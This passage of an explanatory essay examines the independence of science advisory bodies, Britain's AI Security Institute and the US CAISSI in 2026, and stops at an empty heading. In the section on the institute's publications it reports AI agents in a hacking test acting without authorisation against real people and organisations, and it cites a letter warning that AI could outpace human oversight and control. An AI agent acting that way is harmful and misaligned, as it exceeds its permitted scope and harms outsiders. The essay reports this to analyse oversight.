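# Scientific independence and policy demand in government AI institutes and science advisory bodies

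## What are science advisory bodies, and what does independence mean for them?

A science advisory body is a group of experts that reports to a government on what the evidence shows but does not make the decision. Governments use such bodies to judge whether a chemical causes cancer, how fast the climate is warming, whether a medicine works and, since 2023, what the most capable AI models can do. Ministers usually want an answer to a particular question, by a particular date, in a form their officials can act on. The evidence may not be ready by then, or may address a slightly different question. Independence usually refers to whatever stops the minister's needs from distorting the experts' findings. The word covers several separate arrangements, and a body may have one without the others.

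### Four kinds of body

The in-house institute is the type of advisory body closest to government. It is a research body that is legally part of a ministry or agency, and its staff are public employees. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The ministry or agency, called the host department, employs and funds the institute's scientists and can instruct them.

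Members of an expert committee normally keep their own jobs and meet to answer a question. One such committee wrote *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) for the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, a private body with a charter from Congress. The committee's fourteen members included academics, consultants, a chemical company employee and a trade unionist. They worked from October 1981 to January 1983 on how federal agencies should judge the dangers of toxic substances.

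A statutory body is created by an act of the legislature that sets out its duties and powers, so a minister cannot simply close it or change its job. Austria's parliament created one in 2023, the Austrian Council for Sciences, Technology, and Innovation (FORWIT), which has twelve members and its own secretariat. *Quality Management in Science Advice* (Buntfuß and König, 2026), written by two of the secretariat's staff, is an unusually frank account of FORWIT's first years. FORWIT is also a committee of experts, since an advisory body can be of more than one kind.

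International panels report to many governments. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), for example, is organized much like the older climate panel, the IPCC. According to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke, 2026), governments help define IPBES's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. Oweke negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

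### Five powers

A body's legal form is a poor guide to how freely it can report. A better guide is who holds five powers, each of which lets its holder affect a finding in a different way. The 1983 committee is a useful example because the front matter of its report shows who held nearly all of them.

| Power | What its holder can do | Holder in the 1983 study |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the questions (agenda control) | Keep an awkward subject off the list | Congress, by a directive |
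| Appointing and removing people | Choose experts whose views are already known, or drop one who has spoken out | The National Research Council |
| Controlling the money | Starve the work, or let a contract lapse | The Food and Drug Administration, by contract |
| Changing the text | Soften or cut a conclusion | The committee, after review by people other than the authors |
| Deciding on publication | Hold a report back until the decision has passed | The National Academy of Sciences, through its own press |

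The committee took its money from the Food and Drug Administration, one of the four agencies whose methods it was examining. It also had no say over the main questions, but it controlled the text of its report. Frank Press, the council's chairman, wrote to the agency's commissioner that the committee alone was responsible for the contents and findings. The committee had proposed that the Academy host a new scientific board, and Press even used that rule to keep some distance from the committee, writing that the Academy would consider any such request afresh.

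Either FORWIT's own members or a ministry can set its agenda. The members decided for themselves to draw up recommendations for whichever government came out of the 2024 election, and in September 2024 they adopted a text with twelve fields of action. In the next piece of work that Buntfuß and König describe, the science ministry asked the council to put an evaluation of one university's medical faculty into a wider context. Two council members and the managing director wrote the reply. FORWIT published both documents itself.

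IPBES's member governments control much of the agenda and have a say over the summaries, but they leave the assessment of evidence to the experts. An in-house institute starts with none of the five powers. Its host department can require clearance, meaning that officials must approve a text before release, and any freedom the scientists have depends on custom or the department's promises.

The powers also differ in how easily an outsider can detect their misuse. When officials alter a sentence, there is an earlier draft to compare it with and an author who may complain, but when they prevent anyone from studying a question, they leave very little evidence. So a guarantee that officials will not change the text is valuable, but it is weaker evidence of a body's independence than it seems.

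### When governments use advice

A science advisory body can be free to report a finding and still have no one act on it. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues compared water management on the US Great Plains, forecasting of El Niño in the Pacific and southern Africa, international agricultural research, and fisheries in the North Atlantic to find what distinguishes the advice that people use. They concluded that advice influences action when its audience finds it credible (scientifically adequate), salient (relevant to the decision and on time) and legitimate (the product of a fair process that took their interests into account). The journal article that followed, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), claimed only that efforts to bring science into decisions are "more likely to be effective" when they raise all three together.

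Different readers can judge all three differently. Officials in the state capital may consider a groundwater study by the state's geological survey authoritative, while farmers above the aquifer may think it shows little knowledge of local conditions. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Some of the world's best-known biodiversity scientists produced the Global Biodiversity Assessment in the 1990s, but the governments it was meant for largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions the scientists had pursued.

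Improving one of the three often weakens another. Involving officials early helps experts study more useful questions, but outsiders may suspect that the officials shaped the answers too. Excluding officials makes the work look more independent, but its questions become less relevant to the decisions ministers have to make. Including more people for the sake of fairness takes time, and the newcomers may turn the inquiry towards a problem that the original reader does not have. Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, heard the same complaints from scientists and policymakers who worked on biodiversity. They found it hard to combine speed with careful checking, or a clear message with an honest account of uncertainty. The study's evidence was limited to two workshops of eleven people each and eight interviews.

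These tradeoffs are not fixed. Cash and colleagues found that farmers and water managers in southwest Nebraska chose what a model of the aquifer should test, such as the effect of a cap on pumping. Federal and university scientists built the model and kept their own peer review, and two local officials carried messages between the groups. Of the five powers, the users shared control of the agenda, while the scientists kept control of the results. The work became more relevant without an obvious loss of credibility.

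Cash and colleagues' general finding is hard to refute because they say that each quality has a threshold but not where it lies. Whenever advice fails, someone can look back and find a quality that fell short. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, called the concepts "hazy". Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, drew on more than seventy interviews with policymakers in urban water and argued that the three terms mostly reflect scientists' views. Their own list was applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. The framework is best taken as a list of ways advice can fail, and it cannot predict which advice will succeed.

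### The minister's case and the scientist's

Timing is on that list because elected officials often have to decide before the evidence is complete. The National Research Council committee reported, for example, that of more than five million known chemical substances, scientists had tested about 7,000 for their ability to cause cancer, and had firmly linked fewer than thirty agents to cancer in humans. A regulator who insisted on proof in humans would have been deciding to leave almost every chemical unregulated, and people could be harmed if that decision was wrong.

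One policymaker told Sarkki and colleagues that "we cannot wait for three years" for peer-reviewed studies. Even good advice can be worthless if it arrives after the government has acted or when the question is no longer on the political agenda. Another policymaker said that people in government can handle ambiguity, and that results scientists present as absolute truth are harder to work with because policymakers can only obey or ignore them.

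There is also a democratic argument for giving ministers some control over scientific advice. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and public policy, asked in *Watching the Watchers* (2013) who holds scientific advisers to account. Voters can remove a minister but not a committee of toxicologists. A minister who must answer for a decision has a fair claim to choose the question, see interim results and reject the final advice, but not to determine the findings.

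The scientist's case for independence begins with the point that a finding shaped to suit its reader tells that reader nothing. Suppose a minister thinks a chemical is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and asks a committee that reports "safe" for nine in ten safe chemicals and, by mistake, for two in ten harmful ones. A report of "safe" should then raise the minister's confidence that the chemical is safe from 50 to about 82 per cent. If pressure leads the committee to pass six in ten harmful chemicals, the same report should raise it only to 60 per cent. If the committee says "safe" whatever the data show, the minister's confidence should stay at 50 per cent. Pressure therefore makes even a correct report of "safe" less informative. In the extreme case the process becomes policy theatre, a show of scientific scrutiny whose findings cannot affect the decision.

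In practice, pressure tends to be milder and its effects more mixed. A scientist who worked on a UN review of biodiversity, the third Global Biodiversity Outlook, told Sarkki and colleagues that the summary omitted uncertainties about future extinction rates that the scientists had counted among their key findings. A participant in a project on the economics of ecosystems recalled that policymakers expected figures in euros in time for the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen. The participant said it was sometimes hard to support the numbers with science, but that the demand also produced very relevant messages. The early attention strengthened the position of the project's scientists, and they could be more careful about uncertainty later.

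Pressure can also come from sources other than a minister. FORWIT chose the subject of its 2024 recommendations and set its own timetable, with the election in view. According to Buntfuß and König, the council drafted the text first and the secretariat then found references to fit it, which they criticise as rationalisation after the event. Control over the agenda and the text did not ensure that the references came before the draft. Their account rests on one participant's memory, but few institutions willingly disclose such things about themselves.

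### Can facts and choices be kept apart?

If finding facts could be cleanly separated from choosing policies, scientists could do the first and ministers the second, and most of this conflict would go away. Americans argued about such a separation in the late 1970s and early 1980s, after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Industry accused the regulatory agencies of letting policy distort their science, and some critics wanted a single separate organisation to assess risks for all of them. Congress asked for a study of the idea, which led to the 1983 committee.

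The committee defined risk assessment as the use of the factual base to establish what exposure to a hazard does to people's health. It has up to four steps:

- hazard identification: does the substance cause the harm at all?
- dose-response assessment: how does the chance of harm change with the dose?
- exposure assessment: how much of it do people meet, before or after controls?
- risk characterisation: how large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain is the estimate?

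In risk management, the regulator decides what to do by weighing the risk assessment together with engineering, cost, social concerns and politics. The committee urged agencies to keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking and on paper. It also said agencies should write down each assessment, justify its assumptions and submit important assessments to independent scientific review.

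The National Research Council committee did not want to put scientific assessment and policymaking in different organisations. It found that the evidence showed no clear advantage for any one administrative structure, and that separation would "surely reduce" the assessors' ability to deliver timely reports on the matters that regulators cared about. It saw the main problem as a shortage of data, which reorganisation would not fix. The best-known proposal for separating science from policy therefore concerned reasoning and documents, and the committee rejected institutional separation partly to avoid delay, which was also the minister's reason.

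The committee also admitted that policy affects the risk assessment itself. Suppose that 10 per cent of laboratory animals develop tumours at a high dose, and that people are exposed to a thousandth of that dose. If risk is proportional to dose, and people respond as the animals do, the human risk is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000, which means 100 cancers among a million people. If there is a threshold below which the substance does no harm, the risk may be zero. Both assumptions can fit the animal results, and an experiment large enough to distinguish between them may be impractical. The analyst has to choose, and the choice depends partly on which mistake seems worse. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted common guidelines to settle them in advance.

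Jasanoff considered this concession central. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of peer review at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, she argued that no boundary between science and policy exists until advisers draw one in the course of advising, a point she later summarized in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*. The people who draw the boundary also have something to gain from where it falls. In an article on the regulation of carcinogens, Jasanoff described scientists, officials and interest groups each using terms such as "risk assessment" and "peer review" to claim the right to interpret the evidence. A manufacturer facing a ban has a strong incentive to call the straight-line assumption policy rather than science, and the agency has the opposite incentive.

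In *Back from the Brink* (2017), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, she returned to the 1983 report. She argued that the committee, by calling risk assessment a science, had helped to expose agencies to being accused of falling short of a purity that no assessment ever had. She proposed a more modest aim, "serviceable truth", which is knowledge that passes scientific tests, supports a reasoned decision, and assures the people at risk that nobody has sacrificed their interests to "an impossible scientific certainty".

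The objection shows that a body is not neutral merely because it does the science and leaves the policy to others. A body can be independent of ministers and still make value judgements. But choosing an assumption openly, before the results are in, is different from choosing it once somebody knows which answer the minister would like. The committee's plan to agree written guidelines beforehand guards against choosing it that late, whether the assumption is classed as science or policy.

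## How independent is Britain's AI Security Institute?

No act of Parliament protects Britain's AI Security Institute from the ministers it advises. Ministers can change its remit, replace its director, cut its budget or move it to another department, and within three years of its creation they had narrowed its remit and moved it. The institute also has no legal right to see the AI models it tests, so it needs the consent of the companies that make them. In practice it has more freedom than this suggests. It publishes a lot of research, including an embarrassing account of a failure in its own testing, and its directors can write directly to the prime minister.

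### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis). Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of AI development surprised even the three executives. His government set up a taskforce that year to study the most capable models. In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, he announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute. The AI companies had helped persuade the government that it needed such a body, and the institute relied on their cooperation from the start.

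In February 2025 the Labour government changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute. The new emphasis was on national security and crime, including the use of AI to build weapons, attack computer systems or commit fraud. Ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The institute's website still described it as part of the old department for months afterwards.

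The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister and to the officials responsible for spreading the use of AI. At the same time, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 one, to pursue growth and prosperity from AI. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department. The institute, which looks for dangers in AI, therefore answers to people who have promised benefits from it. Its old department had a similar conflict because it also promoted the technology industry, but now the prime minister's own office is committed to delivering those benefits.

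### Who holds the five powers?

Ministers control the institute's agenda, at least in outline. The clearest example is the February 2025 decision to exclude bias from its work. Governments seldom announce such exclusions. Burnham added a task in November 2026, when he promised the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Within those limits, the researchers appear to have a fair amount of freedom. They recently published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. The AI Security Institute also compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies run themselves. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been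 six to ten months. The institute published this result even though it is awkward for any government that hopes to contain dangerous abilities by working with a handful of companies.

The government also appoints the institute's leaders. Before August 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His successor, Henry de Zoete, had been an AI adviser to the government. The law limits patronage by requiring departments to fill most civil service posts on merit after open competition, but it does not give the institute's scientists a say in who leads them.

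The institute's money comes from the government's ordinary budget, and ministers can raise or cut it. The autumn Budget of 2026 included another £500 million, which the institute will share with others, for testing the most advanced AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The institute also has some financial power of its own, because it has given out more than £15 million in research grants, and academics who might otherwise criticise it may hope to receive one.

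It is harder for outsiders to see who controls the text. The institute's staff are civil servants, and the Civil Service Code requires them to present the facts accurately when they advise ministers, without ignoring inconvenient ones. It also forbids them to release official information without authority. The code therefore gives a scientist good grounds for refusing to falsify a finding, but no right to disclose it to the public. Officials in the host department can require the institute to get clearance for anything it wants to release.

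That leaves the decision to publish. Formally it belongs to the government too, but here the institute's record is better than its legal position.

### What the institute publishes

The strongest evidence of the AI Security Institute's openness is a report on its own mistake. *Incident Report* describes what happened during a routine test of hacking ability in July 2026. Staff had given AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer, a cyber security challenge. To find out how dangerous the models could be, the testers had switched off some safety filters and allowed access to the open internet.

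On 28 July the security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's systems. Staff found that agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the live internet. This had happened in 10 of 122 runs of the same challenge. The team contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, and the institute published its account, with a full technical report, on 4 August.

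The institute took a week to admit that its own test had gone wrong, which is fast for a public body, and the move to the Cabinet Office had happened only days before. But the incident had affected outsiders, so the news might have come out anyway. It also reflected badly on the institute, not on a minister's policy. The episode is good evidence that the institute will publish against its own interest, but much weaker evidence that it could publish against the government's.

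The institute also gives away some of its methods, including Inspect, its open-source software for testing models. Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity in the magazine *Tech Policy Press*, say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that several other national institutes and independent testers already use it, including some in the United States. Shared software makes it easier for an outside group to repeat a test and check the result, provided it can use the same model.

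Much of the institute's testing of unreleased models stays private. In early 2024 it said it would generally publish selected results, withhold material that was commercially sensitive or bore on national security, and keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but that total does not show how serious the flaws were or whether the companies fixed them before release.

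There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing a method for getting round a model's safeguards would help criminals, and a company would hesitate to share an unreleased product with testers who might reveal how it works. But secrecy also means that outsiders see only some of the findings and cannot tell how the institute, its host department or the companies selected them.

Findings that support a government warning reach the public more easily. In April 2026 the government wrote an open letter to business leaders about cyberattacks that use AI. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, reported on the letter in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). It cited the institute's recent finding that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model the institute had tested before.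 The finding was useful and timely, and the government had good reason to want people to hear it.

### Access by consent

The five powers do not include access to the models being tested, which matters a great deal to a testing body. A climate panel can read published studies without anyone's permission, but the institute can test a model before release only if the company provides access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would require legislation.

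This voluntary access proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a *Politico* report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The British government had no legal means of requiring the companies to provide access. Access resumed after 17 days, but AI companies release new models every few months, and 17 days can be all the time available to test one before release.

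Dependence on companies may also affect what the institute is willing to publish. A company that thinks a report is unfair can take longer to share its next model, and the institute's managers know this. The pressure in the September episode came from a government and had no evident connection with any finding, so it is not an example of this. The institute is also a research partner of the companies, and has expanded its agreement with Google DeepMind. Working closely with a company's engineers helps testers understand a model, but it also gives them a reason to protect the relationship.

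Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee, raised a related problem with Burnham in November. In the transcript he published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He did not name the evaluator in his question. A company that supplies evidence voluntarily can often set conditions on what the public may read.

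Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on its early access to new models. They want it to help build a British industry of private testing firms and do more research on subjects such as how to verify what an AI agent has done. This would make the institute less dependent on a few American companies, but it would also give it an interest in the success of testing firms whose standards it would help write. Leaving the certification of those firms to a separate body, the UK Accreditation Service, as they propose, would solve part of that problem. They accept that ministers would have to agree to widen the institute's remit, so becoming more independent of the American companies in this way would still depend on the government.

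### Scientists as advisers

Jade Leung held senior posts in both research and policy advice for just over a year. She was the institute's chief technology officer when, in August 2025, she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, first under Keir Starmer and then under Burnham. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister.

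De Zoete travelled in the other direction, from advising the government on AI to directing the institute.

The case for such appointments is that they bring scientific findings to the people who can act on them. Test results on an unreleased model are technical and confidential, and may be out of date within months. An adviser who has worked on the tests can explain to a prime minister what a result means and how sure the testers are, without waiting for a memo to pass through several layers of officials. Leung told The Star that she was kept up at night by how fast the technology was moving compared with the governments that must respond to it. Her double role was one way to narrow that gap. A director who knows Downing Street can also tell his researchers which decisions are coming and when a result would be useful.

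Leung's second job best illustrates the case against them, because she was promoting the government's AI policy while helping to run the body that tests AI for danger. The Cabinet Office said that as adviser she had supported work on economic growth as well as national security. Narayan thanked her for helping to establish AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres, and for securing an AI agreement with Ukraine.

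Suppose the institute had found a serious flaw in a model that ministers were about to introduce across the public services. As chief technology officer, Leung would have wanted the finding stated as plainly as the evidence allowed, but as adviser she would have had to weigh it against the delay, the cost and the government's promises. Readers of the published result could not have known which of these considerations had shaped its wording. The objection holds even if Leung never softened a finding, because the doubt alone makes a reassuring result from the institute less convincing.

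The written assessment that the National Research Council's committee recommended in 1983 would suit the institute too. If the institute wrote down its findings and the reasons for them before its staff advised on policy, later readers could see whether the findings and the advice had become mixed. Private conversations between an adviser and a prime minister leave no such record. Leung's new posts overlap less than the old ones did, but she still has a role in both the institute and the taskforce that drives AI strategy.

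### Parliament's complaint

Ministers had no difficulty reaching the institute's leaders in the summer of 2026, but a committee of MPs did. In July, Byrne's committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. On 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote. He asked for a reply by 15 September and copied in Narayan.

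The delay may have had an innocent cause. The institute changed departments in late July, was dealing with a security incident by the end of that month, and got a new director in August. But the complaint shows how weak the link is between an in-house institute and the legislature. Under the government's own guidance, civil servants give evidence to select committees on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. MPs can question the institute's scientists, but the scientists are not free to disagree with the government when they answer.

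Narayan wrote to Byrne on 23 September about the regulation of AI, but did not mention the institute. He welcomed the committee's plan for a hearing on trust and AI security, looked forward to meeting Byrne in October, and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

The committee published its conclusions on 18 November in *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. It called for an AI regulator separate from the institute.

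There is a practical argument for keeping the institute's research separate from regulation. Companies show the institute their unreleased models partly because it cannot fine them or block a release, and they would probably be more guarded with a body that could. A separate regulator could demand information and impose penalties while the institute continued its research. A single body doing both jobs would also have to judge whether its own tests had been good enough to justify a penalty.

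The main drawback of a new regulator is that it would compete with the institute for staff or else depend on the institute's findings. Few experts can test the most advanced models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against stretching them. A new regulator also would not make the institute more independent of ministers. Parliament could give the regulator strong legal powers and still leave the institute's scientists inside the Cabinet Office, with the same director, budget and rules on publication.

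### The directors' letter

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and the institute's director of research, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the risks of advanced AI. The next afternoon, Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. Downing Street published the full letter, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, while his use of it was still in the news.

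De Zoete and Burnikell reported that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, and did not know whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Their main conclusion, which they stated as a highly uncertain belief, was that on the current course the abilities of AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

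*Burnham*, an article by Self (2026) for Politics.co.uk, includes two further passages. In them, the directors said they knew of no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable models. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only after the acceleration had begun.

These statements are of different kinds. The statement that companies use AI to build AI is an observation, which the institute is well placed to make. The claim that safety techniques lack reliable evidence is a judgement about the research, and other experts can check it. The conclusion about losing control is a forecast. The warning about late evidence comes closest to policy, because a minister who accepts it has a reason to act before there is proof, but it contains no recommendation about what to do. The passages that Burnham read out and those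 that Self quoted describe risks and contain no proposed measures.

Burnham told the committee that he wanted the letter published to start "a new conversation about AI" before Britain took over the G20 presidency in 2027, and that he thought the subject significant enough to begin it in front of MPs. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) confirmed that he had asked the institute to publish the letter, but did not say whether the directors had written it on their own initiative or at his request.

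So the letter became public because the prime minister wanted it to, on the day he announced a policy that it supported. That is no reason to doubt its contents, and a letter written to please him would probably not have included so many statements of uncertainty. But its publication shows little about what would happen to a letter he found unwelcome. If the directors had written that his AI policy was making the country less safe, they would have needed the government's permission to tell anyone else.

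Publication let readers compare the scientists' words with the prime minister's. After reading out the passage on recursive self-improvement, Burnham added that the prospect appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". He also spoke of a "dangerous tipping point", which is much firmer than a belief held with high uncertainty. Burnham had read the directors' caveats aloud, and he released their text the same afternoon. Even so, a Reuters report later that day, in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed the "come a lot closer" remark to the institute's letter. In Byrne's transcript, the remark is Burnham's own.

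The government's answer was quick. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and said he would seek an agreement on AI safety through the G20, to be known as the Manchester Compact. He proposed four principles for it:

- people keep control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
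- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

The institute's closeness to government may have helped its warning, sent on Sunday, become part of the prime minister's case by Monday, but the letter cannot have been the only cause of his intervention. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on Saturday, the day before the letter. He told MPs that his intervention came from the AI companies and other leaders as well as from the institute. The institute's staff had also been talking to him over the same few days, so they may have shaped the policy before they wrote. Those conversations are private, and nobody outside government can separate their effect from that of the companies' lobbying.

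Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed much of his committee's report. The measures Downing Street announced that day did not include the separate regulator the committee had asked for, or a legal right for the institute to test models. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with "independent evaluation". The institute is independent of the companies in that they do not employ or direct its staff, but they can turn the offer down.

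## How independent is the US government's AI testing centre?

The American counterpart of Britain's institute is a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, so the centre is an in-house institute. Like the British one, it has no statute of its own and tests companies' models by agreement, but it had a much harder 2026. The administration dropped one director within days, lost another within months, and reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. The centre then published two more, both of Chinese models. Their methods are fairly sound, and some of the results are favourable to the Chinese companies. Political control is more evident in which evaluations are published than in their methods or results.

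### Three names

President Joe Biden's administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Donald Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), it stayed within NIST and became industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quoted Lutnick's promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by" the old institute's standards.

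By November 2026 the office had a third name, CAISSI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports an executive order requiring the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the new name probably follows from that order.

According to the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its staff test models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and look for backdoors in the systems of America's adversaries. They are also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and to work with the rest of NIST to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The people who compare American models with Chinese ones are therefore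 also responsible for advancing American interests. Their measurements may still be right, but outsiders have good reason to want to see their methods.

### The events of 2026

In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, then dropped him within days. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, and by that account Burns was still going through the hiring process. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

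In May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed a description of the three agreements from its website the same month, without explanation.

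The most serious report came on 9 June, when *The Wall Street Journal*, citing several people familiar with the matter, wrote that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do (relayed in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The administration has not published any such instruction.

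Fall resigned in July, after three months. The evidence here is firmer because two named Commerce spokespeople confirmed the details in Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office on 30 June, also became acting head of the centre. An unnamed official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. That may be true, but the April announcement of his appointment praised his "scientific leadership" and did not call the job temporary. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

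On 8 November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the White House had gained an informal line of control over the centre. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect people who still work there, said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement is hard to check because it may leave no document. The story did not identify the office or describe any finding that had changed as a result.

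Critics in the story feared that officials would alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, as with the British institute's move to the Cabinet Office.

Documents and named officials establish the turnover of directors, but only anonymous sources have described the publication ban and the centre's reporting line to the White House. The Associated Press overstated the ban when it wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST released the centre's evaluations of two Chinese models, one on 17 July and the other on 23 July. On 24 November the centre released a draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. It has also issued guidance on handling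 incidents during training and testing. A ban covering only reports about American models would fit both the anonymous accounts and the public record.

### What the centre publishes about Chinese models

The centre's best-known evaluations are of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST published the first on 30 September 2025, with the words "finds shortcomings and risks" in the headline. The second, published on 1 May 2026, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the centre had tested in April.

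CAISI repeated several of the V4 Pro scores two months later in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a model from another Chinese company. The table compares the percentage scores of both Chinese models with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
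| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language (PortBench) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 32 (estimate) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

How far China lags depends heavily on the test. In mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.8, partly because all four models were close to the maximum score. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 34 points higher than DeepSeek. An official could accurately quote the last two rows to calm the public, or the first two to argue for a bigger research budget.

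The centre avoids favouring any one test by combining results from several with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91 per cent of the time (odds of 10 to 1). The single score is convenient, but it still depends on which tasks the centre included.

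By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

### Did policy shape the results?

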